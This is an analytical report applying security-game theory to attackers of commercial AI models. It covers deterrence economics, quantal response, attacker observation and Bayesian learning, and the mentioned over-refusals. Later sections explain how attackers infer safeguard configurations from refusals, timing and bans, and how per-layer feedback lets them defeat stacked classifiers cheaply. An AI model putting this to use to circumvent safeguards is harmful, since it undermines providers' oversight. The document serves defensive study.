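As an example, let *v* = $1,000 a day, *r* = 0.002 per day per unit of effort, *c* = $5,000 per unit, *m* = 0.01 per day and μ = 0.02 per day. The provider takes 100 days on average to find the weakness and 50 days to repair it after a compromise. The product *m*μ is 0.0002, half of the 0.0004 needed for deterrence. The attacker buys about 2.1 units of effort for $10,400 and has a 29% chance of winning a prize worth $50,000 on average, so the expected profit is about $4,300.

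The table shows how the attacker responds to changes. The last column counts cases without a compromise as zero days.

| Change from the example | Units of effort bought | Chance of compromise | Expected days of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 29% | 14.6 |
| Provider finds weaknesses 50% faster | 1.2 | 13% | 6.7 |
| Provider repairs 50% faster | 0.8 | 13% | 4.5 |
| Provider does either twice as fast | 0 | 0% | 0 |
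| Search effort costs a tenth as much | 17.4 | 78% | 38.8 |

Doubling the repair rate brings *m*μ exactly to the threshold. Faster repair reduces the chance of compromise because it makes the weakness less valuable to whoever finds it. It also shortens any compromise that happens, so it helps more here than an equal improvement in finding weaknesses.

The last row matters for attacks by AI agents, which may make searching much cheaper. If a unit of effort costs $500 and *m* is unchanged, the provider would have to repair a compromise in 2.5 days on average to deter the attacker, compared with 25 days at the original price.

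Attacker effort is a poor guide to how well the defence works. If the provider in the example started with a much lower discovery rate, 0.001 per day, and raised it to 0.005, the attacker would increase effort from 1.7 units to 2.5 to compensate, but the chance of compromise would still fall from 78% to 50%.

Deterrence can also cost more than it is worth. Suppose each day of compromise does $10,000 of damage. The expected loss in the original example is then about $146,000. Doubling the repair rate would deter the attacker and eliminate this loss, but repairing only 50% faster would already cut it to about $45,000. If faster repair is the only improvement the provider can buy, at a constant price per unit, Majumdar and Chavan's conditions imply that full deterrence is the best choice only if doubling the repair rate costs $62,500 or less. If doubling costs $80,000, the provider should buy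 about four-fifths of the increase and accept a 5% chance of compromise. A provider that ignored damage to the public would buy even less.

Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters illustrative. Their simulations closely match their formulas, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that attackers behave this way. They also leave limits on blocking harmless requests to future work, so a provider in this model can fix a weakness without inconveniencing honest users.

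### Reasons to assume the strongest attacker, and the costs

The main reason to assume best response is to avoid underestimating the threat. If the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, every mistake by the attacker helps the defender, so actual losses can't on average exceed the prediction. Kim and colleagues likewise call it a "conservative design principle" to assume that attackers can observe the defence, because a policy that works against attackers who know part of it will probably work against those who know less.

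The assumption also saves the provider from having to estimate how competent attackers are, which can change overnight when someone publishes a jailbreak.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker of this kind to study when an AI company should release a model that can find software flaws. The company can give the model to defenders first and to everyone else later. The attacker cares only about doing damage. Landolt and colleagues say this gives an upper bound on harm, because real attackers have costs and would attack less. But they also assume that defenders can see the attacker's progress perfectly, which makes defence easier than it would really be, so the overall result may not be an upper bound.

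Most real attackers have goals other than maximizing the defender's loss. The guarantee can then fail, because an attacker who makes a mistake may do more damage than one who chooses the best option for their own goal.

The most obvious drawback is overspending. Suppose the provider in the investment game doubles its repair rate because it believes *r* is 0.002, but real attackers are half as productive. Those attackers were already at the deterrence threshold before the increase, so the extra spending deters nobody.

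Planning for the strongest attacker can also increase refusals. Suppose a stricter classifier setting would block another 20,000 honest sessions a month. Against attackers who always choose best, it would prevent ten successful attacks, or one for every 2,000 honest sessions blocked. If most attackers are careless and other layers already stop them, the setting might prevent only two, or one for every 10,000. A provider willing to block up to 5,000 honest sessions to prevent one attack would adopt the setting under the first assumption and reject it under the second.

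A provider that assumes the attacker always chooses best can still fail to deter an attack if it misjudges the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the provider doubles its repair rate to deter an attacker it believes would earn $1,000 a day from a weakness, but the weakness is worth $4,000 a day. The attacker then buys five units of effort and has a 50% chance of success, although the provider predicted no attack.

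Landolt and colleagues had similar trouble with costs. They found no public data on what delaying a release costs a company, so they tried a range of values. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders in their model is 12 weeks if there is one vulnerability to fix and 24 weeks if there are two. Across the model releases they studied, some head start was better than immediate public release in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the models' estimated abilities. The results therefore support giving defenders a head start much more firmly than they support any particular length.

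One way to handle unknown payoffs is to model several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues warn that this makes large security games very hard to solve, because the number of possible guard assignments grows exponentially. A provider choosing among ten configurations against five types of attacker has only 50 combinations to check, and can easily repeat the calculation with different payoffs.

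## Modelling an attacker who chooses with error

An attacker who always chooses the best option responds to even tiny differences in payoff. If one route earns $4,000 and another earns $3,990, the best-response model predicts that nobody takes the second, but real people misjudge differences that small.

Quantal response allows for such mistakes, and modellers mostly use its logit form. If option *i* is worth *U*ᵢ to the attacker, the probability of choosing it is

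P(*i*) = exp(λ*U*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(λ*U*ⱼ),

where exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and the sum includes every option. Dividing one option's probability by another's gives exp(λ(*U*ᵢ − *U*ⱼ)), so the odds depend only on the difference between the two payoffs. At λ = 1 the attacker picks an option that is one unit better about 2.7 times as often, and at λ = 5 about 148 times as often. If staying away counts as an option worth zero, the deterrence threshold in the previous section becomes gradual, with some attackers still trying attacks that lose money on average.

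### Three routes

Suppose attackers can misuse a model in three ways. If they write fraudulent messages with the public version, they gain 5 and the defender loses 10. If they take over a vetted customer's account, they gain 4 and the defender loses 50. If they obtain code for sabotaging a power company, they gain 1 and the defender loses 100. These numbers are invented. The attackers' gains already account for what it takes to evade the safeguards, and the defender's losses include harm to the public.

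At λ = 1 the three exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 205.7. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. The expected loss is then 0.72 × 10 + 0.27 × 50 + 0.01 × 100, or about 21.8 with unrounded probabilities. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a defender whose losses equal the attacker's payoffs of 5, 4 and 1.

| λ | Fraud | Account takeover | Sabotage | Expected loss | Expected loss if it equals the attacker's gain |
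|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 53.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 35% | 8% | 30.9 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 21.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| Infinite (best response) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 5 |

With the original losses, a provider that assumes perfect attackers expects to lose 10, less than half of what it would lose to attackers with λ = 1. Perfect attackers are the worst case if the provider's losses instead equal the attacker's gains.

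For a given configuration, a fully optimal attacker is a conservative assumption when the attacker's favourite route is also the most damaging one. This is roughly true of a saboteur, who wants to do damage, but often not of criminals who want money. Under the logit rule, the expected loss changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance of payoffs and losses, calculated with the current choice probabilities. As attackers choose better, the expected loss therefore rises if routes with higher payoffs tend to do more damage, and falls if they tend to do less.

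The choice of rule can also change what a provider should do. Suppose it can halve the damage from only one route, without changing what attackers earn there. Perfect attackers all use fraud, so the provider should choose fraud, which saves 5. At λ = 1, halving the damage from fraud saves only 3.6, while halving the damage from account takeovers saves 6.6. The two are equally good when exp(−λ) = 0.2, which gives λ ≈ 1.6. When λ is below about 0.23, sabotage is the best route to work on. To make this decision, the provider therefore only needs to know whether λ is above 1.6, below 0.23 or somewhere between.

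### What "error" can mean

One way to derive the logit rule is to add a random amount to each option's payoff and have the attacker choose the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail, the choice probabilities match the logit formula exactly. The standard deviation of the random amounts is about 1.28/λ. If they represent factors the modeller has left out, then λ = 1 means those factors vary each option's payoff with a standard deviation of about 1.3 units.

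The attacker's error may be a miscalculation. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, suggest that working out payoffs takes effort that the model leaves out. For example, an attacker may think a classifier misses 20% of disguised requests when it misses 5%. Such errors should shrink as the attacker gains experience.

Haile and colleagues also allow for preferences that the modeller hasn't included. A criminal may avoid stolen accounts because a partner was once arrested for using one. This looks like a mistake to a modeller who counts only money, but the criminal won't unlearn it with experience and will probably make the same choice next time.

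Limited search is a separate case, because an attacker can't choose a route they don't know exists. The logit formula gives every listed option some probability, however bad, so a modeller who believes nobody has thought of a route yet has to leave it off the list and add it when somebody publishes it.

Finally, the attackers may make no errors at all, and may only seem to because the provider doesn't know their payoffs. In that case, λ measures how well the provider knows those payoffs, and interviewing convicted fraudsters could raise it without any attacker becoming more skilful.

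A good fit to the data proves little, because the random amounts can represent so many things. Haile and colleagues proved that, for some choice of random amounts, quantal response can reproduce any pattern of choices in any single game if every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the modeller requires the amounts either to be independent between options or to have the same distribution. The logit version is more restrictive, because it requires both and also fixes the shape of the distribution. Even so, a better test is to estimate λ from one set of choices and check whether the model then predicts choices in a different game.

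The independence requirement can distort predictions when options are nearly identical. Suppose a modeller lists account takeover twice because two criminal shops sell identical stolen accounts. At λ = 1, the predicted share of attackers who take over accounts rises from 27% to 42%, and the expected loss rises from 21.8 to 27.7, although only the modeller's list has changed. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) suggest a nested version of the rule as a next step for networks that contain copies of the same machine. This version groups near-identical options so that extra copies don't count as wholly new opportunities.

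### From economics to patrol schedules

Quantal response came from statistical models of how individuals choose among options. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995), McKelvey and Palfrey applied these models to games in which every player makes errors and expects the others to make them too. As the errors shrink to zero, the solution approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. They fitted the model to data from several experiments.

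Security researchers usually assume that only the attacker errs. The defender, knowing that the attacker follows the logit rule, commits to the best strategy against it. This solution is called a *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium*. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, compared quantal response with models based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses against gains. Both kinds of model fit participants' choices in a web-based game better than perfect rationality did, and planning for quantal response protected the defender better than the leading earlier method.

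Rahman and colleagues identify PROTECT, a US Coast Guard system designed to protect American ports, as the first real-world use of quantal response. Its adoption shows that the method is practical, but attacks on ports are too rare to show whether attackers choose as quantal response assumes.

### Tests with human subjects

Most of the experiments used an online game called "The guards and treasures", which imitates the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Three guards protect eight gates. The player sees the reward and penalty at each gate, the guards' rewards and penalties, and the probability that each gate is guarded, then chooses one gate to attack.

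*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced MATCH, a rival method that did better than quantal response. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose from attackers' mistakes, without trying to predict what attackers will do. The defender's extra loss from a mistake can be at most β (beta) times the attacker's own loss from it. In the three-route example, an attacker who switches from fraud to account takeover loses 1, and the defender loses another 40. With β = 1, MATCH would reject that configuration and look for one in which the defender's extra loss was no more than 1. Setting β to zero gives the cautious strategy that makes the defender's worst outcome as good as possible, and a very large β gives the ordinary strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

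Pita and colleagues tested both methods on 363 online workers, who played 8,823 games across 104 sets of payoffs. Participants received $1.50, plus or minus 15 cents for each point in a sample of their games. MATCH protected the defender significantly better than quantal response on 42 of 100 new sets of payoffs, and significantly worse on six. The logit rule also described the players poorly, and a statistical test rejected its predictions for 83 of the 100 sets.

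A badly chosen λ might have explained this, so the researchers estimated a separate value for each of 15 sets of payoffs. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. When 41 participants played against the new strategies, MATCH was still significantly better in eight of the 15 cases and quantal response in none. But all 15 were cases where MATCH had already done better, which made this a hard test for quantal response.

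Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the logit rule but changed what it takes as the attacker's payoff. They replaced expected value with a *subjective utility*, a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty:

*w*₁ × (chance of a guard) + *w*₂ × (reward) + *w*₃ × (penalty).

Data from 33 people who played ten games gave weights of −9.85 for the chance of a guard, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. With these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points puts players off as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. At a gate with a reward of 5, a penalty of −5 and a 30% chance of a guard, the same rise lowers the expected value only as much as removing 1.4 points of reward. Players seem to have avoided guards more than expected value justified, at least at gates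 like this one.

The new rule's predictions fitted the choices in 51% of the 100 earlier sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Adding the guards' rewards and penalties to the rule lowered the figure to 44%. Nguyen and colleagues then ran new experiments, for a total of 547 participants and 11,102 games. The next table, which includes the earlier results, counts statistically significant differences in how well each method protected the defender.

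| Version of quantal response | Attackers and setting | Quantal response better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, one λ | Online workers, 8 targets | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Expected value, λ refitted for each set of payoffs | Online workers, 8 targets | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Subjective utility | Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Subjective utility, against an improved MATCH | Online workers, 8 targets | 5 | 14 | 3 |
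| Subjective utility | Security experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, original weights | Online workers, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Subjective utility, refitted weights | Online workers, 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved MATCH used the same subjective utility and a tuned β. Its fairly even result suggests that much of the advantage came from better describing what the players wanted, and less from assuming they choose at random.

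The experts were 27 serving or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Against them, planning with subjective utility and the online workers' weights did better than planning for a perfect attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, significantly so in 19, so even professionals did not choose optimally. To compare the two groups, Nguyen and colleagues went back to ordinary quantal response and estimated a λ of 0.77 for the online workers and 0.91 for the experts. The difference is small for such different groups. Facing two options one point apart, someone with λ = 0.77 picks the better one 68% of the time, and someone with λ = 0.91 picks it 71% of the time.

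None of the participants was a real attacker, and a bad choice cost them at most a dollar or two. They also knew the exact probability of a guard at every gate, whereas nobody attacking a commercial AI model knows its safeguards that precisely. The experiments are good evidence that people deviate from best response even when given all the numbers, but much weaker evidence for any particular value of λ.

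*Monotonic Maximin* assumes only that attackers choose better options at least as often as worse ones. It finds the defence that does best against the most harmful behaviour consistent with that assumption. In the three-route example, that behaviour is random choice, with a loss of 53.3. This approach needs no λ, but it can lead a provider to prepare for attackers who are implausibly bad at choosing.

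### Deriving attack probabilities from the defender's uncertainty

David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed *adversarial risk analysis* in 2009 for a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants or believes. The defender describes this uncertainty with probability distributions, draws one possible attacker from them, and works out what that attacker would do against a given defence. Repeating this thousands of times gives the probability of each attack. The defender does the same for every other available defence and chooses the one with the best expected outcome.

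Suppose attackers in the three-route example always choose the best route, but the provider knows only ranges for their payoffs. Fraud is worth between 3 and 7, account takeover between 2 and 6, and sabotage between 0 and 2. Every value in a range is equally likely, and the three values are independent. Fraud is then the best route in 72% of cases, account takeover in 28%, and sabotage never. The expected loss is about 21.3. These figures are almost the same as for λ = 1, so a provider who sees only the attackers' choices could hardly tell error-prone attackers from perfect ones with varied payoffs.

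If the provider adds an identity check that makes account takeover worth 2 less to every attacker, the modelled chance of a takeover falls from 28% to 3%, and the expected loss falls to about 11.3. A provider that treated 72% and 28% as fixed probabilities would see no benefit in the check, because it would assume that just as many attackers would still take over accounts.

A dispute about terrorism risk centred on whether to assign probabilities to attackers' choices. The US Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment used experts' probabilities for terrorists' choices, such as which pathogen to use. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council criticised the assessment for treating those choices much like random events, and called for models of terrorists as intelligent adversaries who respond to defences. Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in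 2010, arguing that analysts could elicit useful attack probabilities and combine them with other methods. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox replied in 2011 that such probabilities can mislead, partly because attackers may react to the defences the assessment recommends.

A fixed probability can be good enough to estimate this month's losses under the current configuration, but to compare configurations, a provider needs probabilities that change with the configuration. It can get these from either adversarial risk analysis or quantal response.

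Adversarial risk analysis still requires judgement, since somebody has to choose the ranges. It also leads to a regress if the attacker has to guess what the defence is. The defender must then model what the attacker thinks the defender will do, and perhaps what the attacker thinks the defender thinks, so in practice the analyst has to stop at some level.

### Attackers who think only a few steps ahead

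*Level-k* models also assume that people stop reasoning early. A level-0 player chooses at random or follows a simple habit, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and so on. *Cognitive hierarchy* is a variant in which each player believes the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. The mixture usually follows a Poisson distribution, whose parameter τ (tau) is the average depth of reasoning. If τ = 1.5, a level-2 player believes 40% of opponents are at level 0 and 60% at level 1.

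Limited depth of reasoning produces systematic errors. In the previous section, a provider improved its classifiers and a perfect attacker switched to the vetting process. A level-1 attacker who assumes that every route is equally well guarded would keep attacking the classifiers, because that route is easier to try. Under the logit rule, the attacker would shift partly towards vetting. Depth of reasoning matters less when attackers can observe the safeguards, because they don't have to guess what the provider has done.

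*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, October 2026) used a cognitive hierarchy in a cyber-defence game. Eighty online workers from software and IT services each spent 40 rounds protecting one of six points on a simulated network, while a learning program attacked one. Half of the participants also saw probabilities, calculated from the attacker's current policy, of how an attack might move through the network. This information didn't reliably improve their overall protection. In the last ten rounds they protected slightly more data than the other group, but the difference of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.29).

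Participants were more likely to defend the same point again after a success than after a failure. The automated defenders showed no such pattern. A habit like this is predictable, and neither the logit rule nor a fixed depth of reasoning describes it well.

The participants were defenders, so the experiment can't show how deeply human attackers think. Aref and colleagues say it doesn't test cognitive hierarchy as a theory of play. It only labels the human as level 1 and the attacking program as level 0. Participants also chose which version of the game to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

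### Insurance against the wrong attacker model

A provider can plan for error-prone attackers without being sure that it faces them. In the airport example from the previous section, where the dogs are at terminal A on 60% of days, the expected loss is 2.4 only if the attacker, who is indifferent between the terminals, picks terminal B. An attacker who follows the logit rule would pick each terminal half the time, whatever the value of λ, and the expected loss would be 3.2.

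Moving the dogs to A slightly more often is enough to send a perfect attacker to B, but an attacker with λ = 1 barely notices the difference. Against that attacker, the airport does best with the dogs at A on about 69% of days, which lowers the expected loss by about 0.4, to 2.8. If the attacker turns out to be perfect, the expected loss under this schedule is also about 2.8, compared with 2.4 under the original one.

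In August 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested planning for an error-prone attacker on simulated computer networks containing real software flaws. The defender places decoys at random according to probabilities that the attacker can see, and the attacker picks one machine. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, planning for errors mostly did not spread the decoys more widely than planning for an attacker who makes none. In the main game, with 16 machines, the two strategies were nearly the same.

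The advantage came from ties. The strategy designed for a perfect attacker left five machines equally attractive, and its calculated value of −76.92 relied on the attacker picking the one that suited the defender. Attackers who followed the logit rule split their attacks among all five, so the strategy scored between −77.41 and −77.45. Under an older system for scoring the flaws, the same assumption produced a much larger gap, with a calculated value of about −63 and a score of around −80.

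The researchers also varied both the λ that the defender assumed and the attackers' true λ. Planning for quantal response did better in all 144 comparisons across four games. In the main game it gained between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a score of about −77, or less than 1%. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate set of 25 games, each with its own payoff scale. Percentages of such scores also depend on where zero falls on the scale, so the consistency of the result is more informative than the percentages.

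In a harder test, the researchers kept a strategy designed for λ = 2 and tried it against 18 attackers, both within and outside the logit family. It beat the strategy designed for perfect attackers in 12 cases, lost in four and was about level in two. It did best, by up to 1.08 points, against an attacker who resolved near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. Its losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came against attackers who usually or always went for a single best target, including a level-1 attacker.

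In the simulation on a smaller network, the most damaging attackers were moderately error-prone rather than perfect. The defender's best achievable score was −51.2 at λ = 0.5, compared with −47.3 at λ = 0.1 and −48.9 against a perfect attacker.

Something similar can happen with AI safeguards when a provider makes an attack only just unprofitable. In the earlier example, perfect attackers gave up once the vetting process let them through less than 24% of the time. Suppose the provider lowers that rate to 23%. Attackers would then lose an average of $500 by trying the vetting process and $1,000 by trying the classifiers. With λ = 1 and payoffs in thousands of dollars, about half of them would still try one or the other. A wider margin costs the provider more, but it relies less on attackers noticing that they will lose money.

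### Estimating λ

The usual way to estimate λ is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If *n*ᵢ attackers chose option *i*, this λ maximises the sum of *n*ᵢ × log P(*i*) over all options. For the logit rule, this is the λ at which the predicted average payoff equals the observed one.

Suppose a provider observes 100 attacks in the three-route example, of which 60 are fraud, 35 are account takeovers and five are sabotage. The average payoff is 4.45, which gives λ ≈ 0.61 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.81. This interval lies entirely between 0.23 and 1.6, so the provider can conclude that it should reduce the damage from account takeovers first. With only 20 attacks in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.14 to 1.07. Because this extends below 0.23, reducing the damage from sabotage first might be better. These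 estimates assume that the provider detects each kind of attack equally often. If it misses most account takeovers, the attackers in its logs will look more rational than they are.

The calculation also assumes that the payoffs are right. In the formula, λ only multiplies the payoffs, so doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves the predictions unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues could set λ to 1 in their subjective-utility model because rescaling the weights has the same effect as changing λ. A modeller who overstates every payoff tenfold will estimate a λ ten times too small, and may wrongly conclude that the attackers are choosing almost at random.

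A value of λ is meaningful only if the units of the payoffs are specified. Suppose an attacker can earn $4,000 by one route or $3,000 by another. With λ = 0.77 and payoffs in thousands of dollars, the attacker picks the better route 68% of the time. With the same λ and payoffs in dollars, the attacker is practically certain to pick it, and with payoffs in millions, they pick it barely more than half the time.

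The problem affects published work. Rahman and colleagues take their guidance on λ partly from human-subject studies, which they say typically find values between 0.5 and 2. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, rewards and penalties ran from −10 to 10, while an attacker in the simulated networks can gain around 100. The same λ therefore describes a much more accurate attacker in the simulation than in the experiments. Pita and colleagues' estimates, which range from 0.01 to 1.39, suggest that λ may not carry over from one game to another even on a fixed scale.

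A single λ can also fit a mixture of attackers poorly. Suppose half of the attackers always choose the best route and half choose at random. Overall, they choose fraud 67% of the time and each of the other routes 17% of the time. The best-fitting λ is about 0.37, which predicts 36% for account takeover and 12% for sabotage. A provider that relied on this estimate would put too much into protecting accounts. Giving each type of attacker its own λ avoids the problem, if there is enough data to estimate several.

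Skilled attackers may have a higher λ because they judge payoffs better, although the experts in the guards game had only a slightly higher λ than the online workers. Automation could make a bigger difference. Software can try each route many times before committing to one, and if its errors are independent, averaging 25 trials cuts them to a fifth and raises λ about fivefold. In the three-route example, raising λ from 1 to 5 would lower the defender's loss from 21.8 to 10.3, because attackers would concentrate on fraud. If the defender's losses equalled the attackers' gains, the same change would raise the loss from 4.7 to almost 5.

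An automated attacker's λ may also change during an attack. In the experiment by Aref and colleagues, the attacking program made about 66% of its moves at random in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten, because its designers programmed it to explore first. A λ estimated from the early rounds would badly understate how well it chose later. More trials don't help if every copy of an AI agent overlooks the same route.

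None of the studies above fitted λ to attacks on language models. They estimated it from people choosing gates in an online game, or reused those estimates in simulations. Most red-team records would be poor data for estimating λ, because a tester told to attack one classifier isn't choosing between routes. A provider would have to let testers choose among several routes, pay them according to known payoffs and record what they tried first.

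## Modelling what the attacker can see and learn

An attacker can adapt to a configuration only to the extent that they know it. Someone attacking a commercial AI model starts with little information and learns more during the attack, so the modeller has to describe what the attacker knows at the start and how each of the system's responses changes that knowledge.

### What reveals a configuration

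Attackers can learn a lot before sending any requests, from providers' usage policies and system cards and from other users' complaints. Bai (2026), in *I guardrail di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, collected some complaints from the days after Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, wrote that the model refused even to read blog posts that touched on cybersecurity. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, guessed that the classifiers reacted to keywords. Attackers can read such reports for free, but the reports can be wrong. Anthropic describes its classifiers as AI systems, so an attacker who took the keyword theory literally might have worked on the wrong problem.

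Attackers can also learn from a company's replies to its critics. When SecurityWeek asked Anthropic about a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, a spokesperson said that coaxing the model past its own refusals leaves the independent classifiers in place, and that these enforce the strongest protections. The reply reassured customers, but it also confirmed to attackers that the classifiers were the most important layer.

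| Source | When the attacker gets it | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and system cards | Before the attack | Which layers exist and what the provider wants them to stop |
| Other users' reports | Before and during | Which requests recently passed or failed, often with mistakes |
| Refusals, notices and error messages | Seconds after a try | That the try failed, and sometimes which layer stopped it |
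| Response times | Seconds after a try | Possibly whether a check stopped the request before the model began to write |
| Account bans | Hours or weeks later | That the provider detected something, but rarely which try |

Research on patrols makes a similar distinction between prior knowledge and feedback. An attacker who has watched an airport for weeks may know that the dogs are at terminal A on 60% of days, but would need a lookout to see where they are today. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) studies this real-time information, which most earlier models left out, and assumes that it leaks from only one target because gathering it takes a lot of resources.

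In the standard patrol game, as *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains, the attacker has to finish planning before the defender randomly selects that day's patrol. Someone attacking an AI system through prompts can change plans within seconds. Each attempt is also an opportunity to observe the system's response, whereas watching an airport's patrols is separate from attacking it.

### Updating beliefs after each response

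A modeller can represent an attacker's uncertainty by listing the possible configurations and giving each a probability. After every response, the modeller applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each probability by the chance that the configuration would have produced that response, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a provider has either a strict configuration, which stops 90% of disguised requests, or a lax one, which stops 50%. The attacker considers them equally likely and uses a new disguise for each try, so that for a given configuration the results are independent. After one blocked request, the probability of the strict configuration is

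(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%.

A second block raises the figure to 76% and a third to 85%. If the first request had succeeded instead, the figure would have fallen to 17%.

Now suppose the attacker needs only one answer, worth $1,000, and each try costs $200, mostly for accounts. Another try is worthwhile as long as the probability of the strict configuration is below 75%, so this attacker gives up after two blocks. An attacker who knew the configuration would behave differently:

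| Actual configuration | Chance of success if it is secret | Chance of success if the attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 19% | 0%, because the attacker never tries |
| Lax | 75% | Nearly 100%, because the attacker keeps trying |

Secrecy helps the lax provider because some attackers give up too early, but it hurts the strict provider because some attackers who would otherwise have stayed away attack. If half of all providers are strict, the average chance of success is 47% with secrecy and 50% without it.

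A strict provider therefore has a reason to publish evidence that its safeguards are strong, and attackers may start to assume that providers who publish nothing have weak ones. The evidence has to be convincing, because a lax provider would like to make the same claim.

### How much observation to assume

The standard security game assumes that the attacker fully observes the defender's strategy. This fits attackers who do thorough surveillance, but *The Mysteries of Security Games* points out that many do little, and that some defences, such as plainclothes police, are hard to observe.

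Korzhyk and colleagues consider a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can see the defender's strategy. The attacker sees all of it with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. In many games with a single attack, the defender doesn't need to know that probability, because the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so it is also suited to facing an attacker who sees nothing. This doesn't hold in general when the attacker can strike several targets, which is closer to the situation of an attacker with many accounts.

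Most real attackers are somewhere between these extremes. An, Kempe and colleagues, in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012), give the attacker some starting beliefs and a fixed number of observations. If the attacker starts with no preference among the possible patrol schedules, the estimated probability of a schedule is

(times seen + 1) ÷ (observations + number of possible schedules).

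An attacker who sees the dogs at terminal A on three days out of four therefore estimates the probability at 4/6, or 67%, rather than 75%.

Extra observations by the attacker can occasionally help the defender. In one example, a single guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. After one observation, the attacker goes to the target that was unguarded, and the defender's lowest possible expected loss is 0.497. After two observations, the attacker may have seen each target guarded once, in which case it always chooses the slightly more valuable one. By guarding that target about 61% of the time, the defender can cut the expected loss to 0.469. But an attacker who knew the exact probabilities would go to the other target, and the expected loss would be about 0.60. In this example, relying on the attacker's ignorance could therefore lose the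 defender much more than it could gain.

An and colleagues also simulated random games with five targets and payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker made ten observations, a defender who had planned for only one did 41 points worse than a defender who had planned for ten. When the attacker made one observation, planning for ten lowered the defender's payoff by 21 points. Overestimating what attackers see was generally safer than underestimating it, but assuming full observation still lowered the payoff by 26 points when the attacker made ten observations and by 49 when the attacker made one. However, these defenders knew the attacker's starting beliefs, which an AI provider does not know.

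*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) is more favourable to the standard assumption that the attacker knows the defender's strategy, but only for games in which the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. In these games, mistakes the attacker makes through ignorance or for any other reason can't increase the defender's loss. A defender who relies on the assumption only misses the benefit of exploiting the attacker's ignorance, and that benefit shrinks as the attacker makes more observations. For one guard who can cover one target, with payoffs between −1 and 1, the paper's proof limits the missed benefit to at most 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000.

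At 5 cents a query, an automated attacker could make 10,000 queries for $500, although one query reveals much less than seeing a whole patrol once. It therefore seems reasonable to assume full observation for a saboteur who wants to cause damage, but that assumption is harder to justify for criminals who want money. Blum and colleagues give an example in which the attacker's and defender's interests are not directly opposed, and the defender's shortfall stays close to 0.5 even after many observations.

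Attackers also choose how long to watch. In An, Brown and colleagues, in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (2013), the attacker decides after each observation whether to pay for another or to attack. Later observations change the attacker's beliefs less and less but cost the same, so the number of observations has a limit. With no initial preference among schedules, the attacker stops watching once the number of observations exceeds

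(largest gap between reward and penalty at any target ÷ cost of an observation) − number of schedules − 1.

In the earlier airport example, the largest gap is 9 and there are two schedules. If each observation lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5, the attacker makes at most 16 observations; at 0.05, the limit is 178.

Each observation of an AI model costs the attacker the price of the query plus a share of the price of the account, which they may lose. If a $20 account lasts 15 queries before it is banned, bans add $1.33 to the cost of each 5-cent query. Account bans therefore limit how much attackers can afford to learn, even if no banned account came close to getting a harmful answer.

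### When feedback undoes the product rule

If the layers are independent, multiplying the chances of passing each one gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but an attacker who gets detailed feedback doesn't have to pass every layer by luck on the same attempt.

Suppose there are two independent layers, and each lets through one variant of a request in 100. Each try then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, so an attacker who sees only whether the whole request succeeded needs 10,000 tries on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped a request can look for something that passes the first layer, which takes 100 tries on average, then keep it while looking for something that passes the second, for a total of about 200. With a third such layer, the average would be a million tries without this feedback and 300 with it.

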